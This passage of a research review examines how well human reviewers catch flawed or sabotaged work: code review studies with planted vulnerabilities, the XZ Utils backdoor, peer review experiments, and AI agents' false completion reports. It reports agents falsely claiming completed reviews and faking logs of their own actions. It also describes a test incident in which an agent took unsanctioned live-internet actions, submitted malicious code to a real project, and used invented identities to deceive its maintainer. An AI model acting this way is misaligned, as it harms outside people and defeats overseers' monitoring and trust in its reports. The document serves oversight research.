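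An agent's false claim of a complete review can hide defects from a person who relies on it. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers would have known to look again. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so it is probably less common in everyday use.

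The session records usually contain enough to expose a false claim. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the record. It found 87% of the claims that the researchers had judged unfaithful, and about 91% of the claims it flagged were flagged correctly. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. A developer could do the same comparison by hand, but the report was meant to spare them from reading the whole record.

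### From accidental defects to deliberate ones

None of these studies involved an agent that set out to do harm. Their results are still relevant to deliberate harm, because a reviewer sees the same code whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate. If 39% of reviewers would find and fix a particular accidental flaw, about 39% would find and fix the same flaw if an agent had put it there on purpose.

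The average over many flaws applies less readily to a deliberate agent, which could choose which flaws to introduce. That choice might matter a lot, given the range from 8% to 75%. But the agent might struggle to choose well, since even the researchers who designed the defects did not foresee which ones people would miss. A capable agent that had seen a great deal of code review might predict this better than they did. A saboteur also needs a flaw with a particular effect, which narrows the choice and may require code that the task does not need. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57% said they looked harder for unnecessarily large or complex changes when an AI had written much of the code. No result here settles whether these obstacles outweigh the advantage of choosing the flaw.

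Training may also select for accidental defects that are hard to spot. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training could reward agents for appearing to finish a task when the grader cannot tell whether they did. If they are right, training would tend to remove the mistakes that graders notice and leave the rest, so even an agent with no harmful aim would produce flaws that pass review unusually well.

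Accidental defects tend to be discovered. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent said it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and got the same error. A deliberate flaw need not interfere with anything the user is trying to do, so it could go unnoticed for much longer. Records of the defects that developers eventually find are therefore a poor guide to how many deliberate ones they would find.

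False reports are also too common to be much use as a sign of bad intent. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves sabotage and the agent's report on such a session always contains a false claim. If 37% of ordinary reports also contain one, finding a false claim raises the probability of sabotage only to about 1 in 3,700. A developer who attributes false claims to carelessness will almost always be right, but will miss the rare case of sabotage.

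Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring intent and checking only whether the record shows the agent doing what it reported. This check works equally well on careless and deliberate false claims if the record is genuine. They cite an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found clear evidence that agents had faked entries in the record of their own actions.

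## Planted security flaws in ordinary code review

Many software projects require code review, in which at least one other programmer reads a change before it joins the shared code. The person who asks an agent for code is therefore often not the last one to check it. Code review is much older than AI agents, so researchers have had years to measure what it misses.

### What reviewers look for

The author of a change uploads it with a short description. Review software notifies the reviewers and shows them the old and new versions side by side. They comment on particular lines, and the author uploads revisions until the reviewers approve the change or the author abandons it. Google requires another engineer to check that the code is appropriate and "does what the author claims it does", and an owner of that part of the code to agree that it belongs there. A change can pass both checks and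 still contain a security flaw, because code can do what its author claims and also do something the author never mentioned.

Few code reviewers mention security when asked what they look for. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 people who review code for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*. In response to an open question about what kinds of issue they focused on, nine mentioned security and 23 mentioned performance. When later asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it. The 111 probably include some people who gave the answer they thought they should give, and the nine leave out anyone who checks for security but didn't think to list it.

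Braz and Bacchelli also interviewed ten developers, seven of whom assumed that some other team or part of the system took care of security. One developer who worked on an application's user interface thought security was more the responsibility of the people who handled the data. But only 21 of the 182 survey respondents said that security experts reviewed their changes.

*A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) reports that about 1% of reviewers' comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concern security. Reviewers may neglect security, or most changes may contain no security flaw to comment on. Experiments with known flaws can help distinguish these explanations.

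### Thirty hired developers

In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application. It had seven known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) of three common types. The developers knew they were looking for security problems, but none found all seven.

More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between good and bad reviewers probably came from how readily they reported things. A team that picked reviewers by the number of real flaws they found would also get more false alarms.

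### Two flaws with the same cause

The developers in that experiment had been told what to look for. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) studied what developers find when nobody mentions security. They recruited 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience, and told them only that the study was about improving code review.

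Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug and one of two vulnerabilities in the change. Both vulnerabilities arose because the program used outside input without checking that it was safe. For 80 participants, the input went into a database query, a mistake that security textbooks routinely use as an example. For the other 66, the input was a quantity, a case with no such stock example. Participants could recognise either flaw from the code they were shown.

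Of the reviewers, 52 of 80 (65%) found the textbook flaw and 14 of 66 (21%) found the less familiar one. About half of each group found the ordinary bug (39 of 80 and 37 of 66), which is a lower rate than for the textbook flaw but much higher than for the less familiar one. Reviewers therefore weren't generally worse at finding vulnerabilities than at finding the ordinary bug.

Reviewers who caught the textbook flaw mostly said it was common and easy to spot, or that they had seen it before, while those who caught the other flaw mostly credited a habit, such as checking all user input. That habit would have caught both flaws, whereas recognising a known example works only for flaws that resemble it.

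After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where, and let them look again. Of the 80 people who had missed the one in their code, 60 missed it again.

| | Textbook flaw | Less familiar flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 80 | 66 |

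The warning helped nearly half of the reviewers who had missed the textbook flaw, but only about one in seven of those who had missed the other flaw. Most of the people it helped said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A few said they had noticed the flaw the first time but had not been confident enough to report it, so some of the recorded misses were flaws that reviewers had suspected.

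People who never found the textbook flaw most often blamed a lack of knowledge, which a reminder can't supply even if it redirects their attention. Explanations for missing the unfamiliar flaw were more mixed. Some people blamed inattention, and some said they had concentrated on other aspects of the code. Eight were satisfied with finding the ordinary bug because they thought it was the vulnerability. Across all participants, though, finding the bug made no clear difference to whether someone found the vulnerability.

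Some of the 20 extra catches may be due to participants getting a second look at the code rather than to the warning. At work, a manager can ask reviewers to keep security in mind, but nobody can tell them that a particular change definitely contains a vulnerability.

### Asking people to think about security

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested that simpler request. They gave 150 new participants a 160-line change that registered users for a web service and contained two planted vulnerabilities. The code recorded personal information in an error log and protected passwords with an outdated method.

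The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received no instructions about security. The second was told to review the code for security problems. The other two received the same instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items that all applied to this change. Both checklists covered both flaws.

| Group | Found the log flaw | Found the password flaw |
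|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Instructions only | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instructions and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Across the three instructed groups, 46% found the log flaw and 62% found the password flaw. Each person reviewed the code only once and the instructions were randomly assigned, so this is better evidence that a reminder helps than the second look in the 2021 experiment was. The 3% is uncertain because it comes from only 33 people. The true rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%, but that would still be far below 46%.

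Braz and colleagues summarise the result by saying that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. The eight is a ratio of odds, which are the number of people who succeeded divided by the number who failed. It matches the counts of people who found at least one of the two flaws:

- Without instructions, 8 of 33 people: odds of 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32
- With instructions, 84 of 117 people: odds of 84 ÷ 33 = 2.55
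- Ratio of the odds: 2.55 ÷ 0.32, or about 8
- Ratio of the shares: 72% ÷ 24%, or about 3

In everyday language, then, instructed reviewers were about three times as likely to find something. The "seven times more likely" figure from the 2021 experiment can mislead in the same way. Its participants found the textbook flaw at a rate of 65% and the other one at 21%, so they were about three times as likely to find the textbook flaw.

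The instruction takes almost no effort to give, but following it may have drawbacks. Someone told to look for vulnerabilities will probably suspect more of them, and neither experiment reports how often people flagged harmless code. The participants also read the instruction once, for a single review. Programmers who saw the same sentence above every change might soon stop noticing it, much as users stop reading approval prompts.

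### Why the checklists added so little

Neither checklist measurably improved on the instruction alone. The tailored checklist had no lead on the log flaw. Its lead of 7 percentage points on the password flaw has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect there.

This is partly because some people ignored the checklist or read it only after their review. Others went through it but didn't know enough to answer its questions. One participant who missed the password flaw had called the outdated method "a good choice". A checklist can direct such a reviewer to the flawed line, but the reviewer will still approve it. Even so, 32 of the 76 people who had a checklist thought it had helped, including some who said it had made them look again.

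Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues got their best results with a checklist when people judged an agent's answers, but they tested each display on different tasks. In the code review study, everyone reviewed the same code, which makes the comparison fairer. The Grunde-McLaughlin checklist also listed the requirements of a particular question and the agent's assumptions about it, while even the tailored security checklist contained only general questions that applied to the code.

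### How far the rates carry over

Across the two experiments, between 3% and 65% of reviewers found a given vulnerability when nobody had mentioned security. When reviewers received a security warning or instruction, the range was 32% to 81%. Four vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the detection rate for a typical one.

In 2021 the researchers also discarded reviews in which the participant had made no remarks, and in 2022 they removed people who had neither commented on the code nor engaged with the follow-up questions. These exclusions make sense for testing whether people who try can find a flaw, but they leave out much of the careless approval that Anthropic's trial of dangerous commands measured. The detection rates are therefore probably too high for workplaces where some reviewers approve changes without reading them. Both code changes were also short, which may have made the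 flaws easier to find. On the other hand, nothing depended on the code, so participants may have been less careful.

Before the 2022 experiment began, two professional security engineers tried out the material. They read the code before the checklist, and both pointed out the two flaws. Two people are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that these flaws looked harmless only to reviewers who lacked specialist knowledge or had no reason to think about security. A programmer whom most employers would consider competent may lack both.

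### What reviewers at Chromium OS caught and missed

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied records of real reviews rather than running an experiment. The reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source operating system on which Google bases ChromeOS. The project requires a review of every change.

The researchers collected 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019. They searched the comments for security-related words, read the likely matches, and confirmed 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect, or about one in 785. The search will have missed some catches. If that figure is roughly right, though, a programmer who reviews five changes a day would catch a security defect about once in seven months of work, so it isn't surprising that few reviewers think of security first.

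To find security defects that reviewers had missed, Paul and colleagues started with 239 that the project later discovered and fixed. They traced these to 374 contributing changes, each of which a reviewer had approved.

The 516 catches are 58% of the 890 reviews, but that is not a catch rate, because the researchers gathered the two groups by different methods and, as with other real cases, nobody knows how many defects are still undiscovered. The data can still show how the two groups of reviews differ. Medical researchers use the same design when they compare the pasts of people with and without a disease.

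Paul and colleagues built a statistical model from features of each review. Given one review that caught a defect and one that missed one, the model could tell which was which about 91% of the time. Misses were more common under these conditions:

- The change was spread over more folders.
- The reviewer had done more reviews in total.
- Programmers had changed the file more often in the past.
- Reviewers had left more comments on the file during the review.

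Reviewers were more likely to catch a security flaw when they had often reviewed that file before, when they and the author had reviewed more of each other's work, and when the review took longer. The odds of a catch were also about four and a half times as high when the author had described the change as a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers read fixes more warily.

Some of these correlations may not be causal. For example, finding a defect itself lengthens a review, because the reviewer sends the change back for repair. Reviewers also usually caught defects they could recognise from a few lines, and usually missed those that required running the code or understanding much more of the system.

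The finding about busy reviewers is harder to explain. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may be tired or have less time for each review, or that finding vulnerabilities may take skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't build. But in the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the planted flaw. Both results could be true if regular practice helps but a heavy workload hurts, though neither study tested this.

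Years of professional experience also made no clear difference in either of the Braz experiments, which agrees with the result from the 30 hired developers. Participants who said they think about vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to succeed in the 2021 experiment, and to find the log flaw in the 2022 one. General skill seemed to help more with the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, perhaps because those were ordinary logic errors.

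### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer may have the knowledge or habit that the first lacks. Of the 66 people who reviewed code with the less familiar flaw in 2021, 21% found it in the first review. If a team had drawn two of them at random, at least one would have found it about 38% of the time. With five people, that figure would have been about 70%.

In Chromium OS, the number of reviewers made no measurable difference to whether a review caught the defect. Projects may assign more people to changes that are harder to review, which would hide any gain. The calculation also assumes that reviewers work independently and that each does a full review. Colleagues often share the same training and its gaps, and each may rely on the other. A second reviewer adds little if they assume that someone else has dealt with security, as most of the developers interviewed by Braz and Bacchelli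 did.

### When an AI assistant wrote the code

Programmers who write code by hand have at least one chance to think about security before anyone reviews the code, but AI assistants may remove that chance. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied professional engineers with different amounts of exposure to AI tools and found that their thinking about security had shifted from writing code to reviewing it. If so, security now depends more on review, when few people mention it unprompted. How long the engineers had worked with or without AI did not reliably predict how well they did on security in the sessions.

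Telling people that security matters may also help less when they are working with an AI coding assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew that the researchers would assess security, but only a few explicitly considered it while using Copilot. Nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without Copilot, and many did not realise that their final code was insecure.

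This doesn't contradict the 2022 finding that instructions helped, because reviewers in that study only had to notice one flaw, while developers in the Copilot study had to write code with none. Still, the developers who accepted Copilot's insecure suggestions were in effect reviewing its work, and they did so poorly even though they knew security counted. Asking Copilot specific questions about security sometimes produced safer code but did not reliably find every mistake.

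An AI tool could also review the change. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave Copilot's review feature samples of code with known vulnerabilities. It frequently missed serious ones and commented mainly on minor issues such as style and spelling. Models have become much better at security work since then, so the result is a poor guide to current tools. Human reviewers have the same weakness. Braz and Bacchelli quote a senior developer at Microsoft who had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed the security problems.

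## Malicious contributions to open-source software

The participants in those experiments had little besides the code to judge. In open-source software, anyone can read the code and propose changes, so a reviewer also has to judge the contributor, who is often a stranger. The maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, may rely heavily on the contributor's past behavior.

In two documented cases, a contributor tried to get malicious code into a real project. An attacker succeeded with XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, after more than two years of helpful work. An AI agent that the UK government was testing tried the same with a smaller project and failed within days.

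### Two years of useful work

Lasse Collin designed XZ's file format in the 2000s, with help from others, and maintained the program without pay. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs from public messages and project records how an attacker using the name Jia Tan took over much of the maintenance.

Tan sent a first small patch, or proposed change, in October 2021 and several more over the following months. Cox thinks these patches look fine even in retrospect. From April 2022, newcomers to the project's mailing list complained that Collin was too slow. One wrote that Collin had lost interest, and another suggested that he hand the project over. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". In late June he wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

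The complaints were probably part of the attack. Many of the senders' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks someone invented these people to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

By the end of 2022 Tan was a co-maintainer and could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Tan published a release of XZ for the first time in March 2023 and spent most of the next year on what looked like routine upkeep. The first release with a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that used the software, came out on 24 February 2024, nearly 28 months after Tan's first patch.

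It is only partly right to call this a failure of code review. Collin's most important decision was about a person, and once he had made it, Tan's code no longer had to get past him. A few relevant changes did pass through other people's hands:

- In 2021 the same account made a change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a function with a less secure one. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, nobody noticed at the time.
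- In June 2023 Collin accepted and reworked two patches from another newcomer. The attack later relied on them, but Cox says they could have been an innocent attempt to make the program faster.
- In February 2024 a change that disabled a protective feature went in under Collin's name. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the fault in it, although Tan may have forged the name.

The libarchive change and the disabled feature were flaws that a careful reader could have found. The patches from June 2023 were harmless on their own, so even a perfect reviewer would have had no reason to refuse them.

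### Slow logins

Debian and Fedora, two organisations that assemble complete versions of Linux, added the new XZ release to their development and test versions. Users of another Linux version reported crashes on the day of the release, and Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, began to see errors in early March. Tan responded with what looked like ordinary bug fixes. These reports were weak evidence of an attack, because new software often has bugs and Cox attributes the crashes to a real bug.

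Andres Freund, who works on the database program PostgreSQL, discovered the backdoor while investigating slow logins. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes that Freund said he was not a security analyst and had found the backdoor by accident. He told Debian privately on 28 March and warned the public a day later, 34 days after the release. Debian had moved to the newest backdoored version on 27 March, after people posting under several unfamiliar names pressed for the update.

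Freund started with a visible problem to explain, as did the participants whose own tests exposed a silent defect. A person reading code usually has no such sign that something is wrong. His success is therefore weak evidence about whether he or anyone else would have found the backdoor by reading the code.

### What a good record proves

*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight commits (recorded changes) with malicious code in XZ and describes most of the rest of Tan's activity as standard open-source work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) credits Tan with over 500 patches in several projects. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that most of Tan's legitimate work on XZ is still in the program.

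The two counts cover different sets of projects, but they suggest that very roughly 1.6% of Tan's contributions were malicious. Someone who checked ten at random would have had about an 85% chance of seeing only harmless ones (0.984¹⁰). Someone who checked when Tan was promoted would have found even less, because *Wolves in the Repository* dates the first backdoor commit to January 2024.

A record like Tan's is good evidence of skill and commitment but weaker evidence of intent, because an attacker who is willing to wait can produce the same record as an honest volunteer. Suppose that one new contributor in 10,000 plans an attack and that nine out of ten attackers act within a year. Among contributors with a clean first year, about one in 100,000 is an attacker, a tenth of the original rate. If the remaining attackers all wait three years, a clean second year provides no further evidence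 that a contributor is honest.

Trust of this kind is still reasonable, and volunteer projects could hardly do without it. The problem in XZ was that trust replaced inspection. Once promoted, Tan could do far more damage than a newcomer could, and Tan's work was checked less. An attacker with a co-maintainer's rights is in much the same position as an insider in a company or government.

Knowing a contributor well can also make review better. In the Chromium OS records, reviewers caught more security defects when they and the author had reviewed more of each other's work. Those defects were presumably accidental, though. Knowing a colleague's habits may help a reviewer predict that person's mistakes, but someone who plants a flaw on purpose doesn't have to follow their habits.

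Requiring a second person to approve every change, including a maintainer's own, would have meant that someone checked Tan's changes before they reached users. Chromium OS has such a rule, but it also has Google's support, while XZ relied on Collin, who was already struggling to keep up. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that a new Linux Foundation project called Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical software that nobody maintains. XZ had a maintainer, so Akrites would have helped only if Collin had given up.

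Another approach is to vet contributors more closely. Participants at a July 2025 government meeting on software security, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), stressed the importance of identifying who had helped to develop software and assessing how far to trust them. With XZ, everyone could see which account had made the changes, and Collin had more than a year to assess its owner before the promotion. *Beneath the Mask* examines whether contribution data could reveal malicious contributors automatically. But *Wolves in the Repository* notes that Tan's pattern of work is hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer's. Attackers are also rare, so such a system would mostly flag innocent people, many of whom the projects badly need.

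### An agent with no record at all

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off their developers' filters against misuse for hacking.

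In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models. As The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out, the institute has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

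That agent had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and mistakenly settled on the work of two real developers. It proposed adding malicious code to myNetwork, a network scanning program that one of them maintained, and invented identities to press for the code's approval.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware in the proposed change, according to Reuters (2026). He was looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 internship rejections. He posted a warning, but two other users, both controlled by the agent, insisted he was wrong. Demir said their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude to help assess it. This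 confirmed his view, and the maintainer eventually refused the change "for security reasons".

A human maintainer refused the code, but only after a public warning from someone with no role in the project. AISI says the maintainer caught the code. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether they would have found the problem without the warning.

The institute's staff learned of the activity on the morning of 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious proposal and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The first unsanctioned action had taken place three days earlier, but until the alert nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened. Ciaran Martin, former head of the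 UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that the failure common to this and other recent incidents was a lack of monitoring.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, because it depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Even Demir's careful test carried some risk, because the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where he ran the code, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026).

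### How much the test conditions explain

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute similarly told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this view, the incident mainly reflects how people set up the test.

The test conditions clearly affected the agents' behavior. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders, and in some runs an incorrect prompt implied that they could not solve the task within its intended scope. But AISI says agents also behaved this way in some runs with the correct instructions. In August it warned that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its evidence so far was mixed.

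In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) note that the agent had described the people it was attacking as simulated. They later took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that the attack would do real harm and was out of scope. With 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

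Järviniemi and colleagues think this points to a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

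In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and two never did. Anthropic's newer models had low rates but were more likely to suspect an alignment test, so it is unclear how much their behaviour had improved. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. These figures count attempts and do not measure how often a human maintainer would have accepted the code.

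What Mythos 5 said when questioned differed from what it did, so a supervisor who asked whether its next step would harm a real person might often have received a correct warning. But the agent's own reasoning might not have prompted the supervisor to ask. In 43% to 89% of the simulated attacks, depending on the model, the reasoning never mentioned harm to real people or systems. If a model wrongly states that its target is simulated, its reasoning can also reassure a reader who doesn't check the claim.

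AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and by October it was sharing its transcripts for that review. METR does not appear to have published the review by early December 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a separate agreement between METR and Anthropic covers incidents in Anthropic's tests.

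### What people knew about the contributor

| | XZ Utils | myNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor's record on the project | More than two years of useful work | None known |
| Contributor needed approval | Not by the time of the attack | Yes |
| Who noticed the malicious code | An engineer investigating slow logins | A student reading a proposed change |
| When | About five weeks after release | Before the maintainer had accepted it |
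| Code reached users | Yes, in development and test versions | No |

People on the XZ project had good reasons to trust Tan and weren't required to inspect Tan's changes. On myNetwork, the agent needed someone else's agreement and had no track record that people might have relied on instead of inspecting its work. This difference is consistent with the idea that trust can weaken review, but two cases can't isolate the effect of trust. Cox describes the XZ backdoor as very subtle and carefully hidden, so a reviewer who had never heard of Tan might also have missed it. The agent was also unlucky, because someone with the right skills happened to look at an obscure project that week.

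AISI lists caution about AI-generated code among the good practices that prevented the worst outcomes. That caution played no part in Demir's warning. He told Reuters that he thought he was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me", and that he had not thought an AI could lie to real developers. If he had known it was an AI, he might have been more inclined to believe its denials. What the maintainer suspected is unknown. None of these accounts mentions AI authorship in the XZ case.

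Maintainers who want to be more careful with AI-written contributions also have to identify them. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent that built up a record of accepted contributions, then cited them as credentials when it emailed maintainers to sell consulting services. It did not disclose on GitHub, where it contributed, that it was an AI. TechNadu doesn't suggest that the agent's code was harmful. Still, a long record used to screen out impatient attackers because it took somebody a lot of time to build. If agents can produce such records with little effort, the records are weaker evidence.

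An attacker may also use somebody else's reputation. Bansal, in *Rogue AI Agent Infiltrates Fedora Project, Merges Malicious Code via Compromised Credentials*, summarises a report that an agent with a Fedora developer's stolen credentials persuaded a maintainer to accept a patch. The patch is described as "malicious" in the headline but "questionable" in the summary, so it is unclear whether this is a third case of harmful code that passed review. If the report is right, the maintainer was relying on the developer's record, which had nothing to do with the agent.

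### The cases nobody found

Two attacks, one of which got through, are almost no evidence of how often maintainers catch malicious contributions. Even if they were a random sample of such attacks, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The experiments on planted flaws are better evidence about detection, although the reviewers in them didn't face a contributor who argued back.

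The two cases are also far from a random sample, because undiscovered attacks can't appear in the record. Suppose attackers try 20 times and maintainers refuse ten of the attempts. If all the refusals are public and people later discover two of the ten attacks that got through, the catch rate among known cases will be 10 in 12, or 83%, when the true rate is 50%. But maintainers may close a suspicious proposal without telling anyone. If only one of the ten refusals becomes public, the rate among known cases will be 1 in 3. Without knowing how many cases of each kind stay hidden, we can't tell whether the public record makes review look better or worse than it is.

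Even an organisation that keeps full records can easily miss a case, as Anthropic did when it searched for break-ins during its own tests. In the search behind its July announcement, Anthropic overlooked a set of test runs with internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company came across those runs in August and found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

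AISI has a record of every run in its test, so its list of 19 actions is probably close to complete for those 122 runs. It is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Open-source projects have no equivalent record of what their contributors intended. Tan might still be a co-maintainer of XZ with an excellent track record if the logins had not been slow.

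## Sabotaged and flawed research

Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor by investigating slow logins. A wrong research result often leaves no such clue. If a study wrongly concludes that a safety measure works, the paper can read just like a correct one, and nothing visibly fails until somebody relies on that conclusion.

Research is also hard to review because a wrong result can come from a choice that experts would defend. Suppose a researcher compares two diets, and some participants quit after a week. There are respectable arguments both for counting these people and for leaving them out, and the two analyses may favour different diets. A reviewer can ask to see both, but a study involves many such choices. It is also hard to identify sabotage from a choice that an honest researcher could have made. If the fault is in how the researcher collected the data, no new analysis will reveal it,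 and the reviewer would have to repeat the experiment.

Referees, the researchers who review papers for journals and conferences, don't have time for that. In a trial at the medical journal BMJ, untrained reviewers spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Even a serious attempt to repeat the work can leave it unclear whether the paper is right. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a researcher who tried to rebuild the work in 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The other 93 or so weren't necessarily wrong, since a paper can leave out a detail needed to repeat the work.

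### Errors planted in manuscripts

Three experiments at medical journals measured what reviewers notice when they have only the manuscript. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent all 262 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a made-up report of a drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who returned a review found, on average, about a third of the major errors and just under a quarter of the minor ones. About two thirds did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

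Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, half commented on two weaknesses or fewer, and nobody commented on more than five. They reported the experiment in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* and published the full study in 1998.

The largest experiment was at the BMJ. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and over the course of the study sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

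| Experiment | Reviews | Major errors or weaknesses planted | Typical number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | 3.4 (34%) |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418–522 | 9 | 2.58 (29%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 418–522 | 9 | 2.71 (30%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 418–522 | 9 | 3.0 (33%) |

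The results are remarkably similar, given that the journals, papers and errors differed. They are also old, and all of them come from medicine.

Reviewers can miss most of a paper's errors and still reject it. Of the 199 reviewers in the Baxt experiment who made a recommendation, 15 wanted to accept the manuscript as it was. Those 15 had found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for the 117 who wanted to reject it. Similarly, in the study by Schroter and colleagues, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had found its most frequently noticed error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding errors presumably leads reviewers to reject a paper, but reviewers who have already decided to reject it also have a reason to list more errors.

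These papers were much more flawed than a sabotaged paper would need to be. Suppose a referee has a 30% chance of noticing any given major error, and the misses are independent. The referee would miss all nine errors in a paper only 4% of the time (0.7⁹), but would miss a single error 70% of the time. Three referees would all miss that single error 34% of the time (0.7³). The 34% is probably too low, because some errors are harder for every referee to notice. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly, which suggests that an extra referee often notices something the others missed.

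The counts may also understate what referees saw. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist who had unknowingly reviewed a BMJ test paper with eight errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. An experimenter would score that review at most three out of eight, even though the flaws it listed were enough to reject the paper.

### What training and instructions changed

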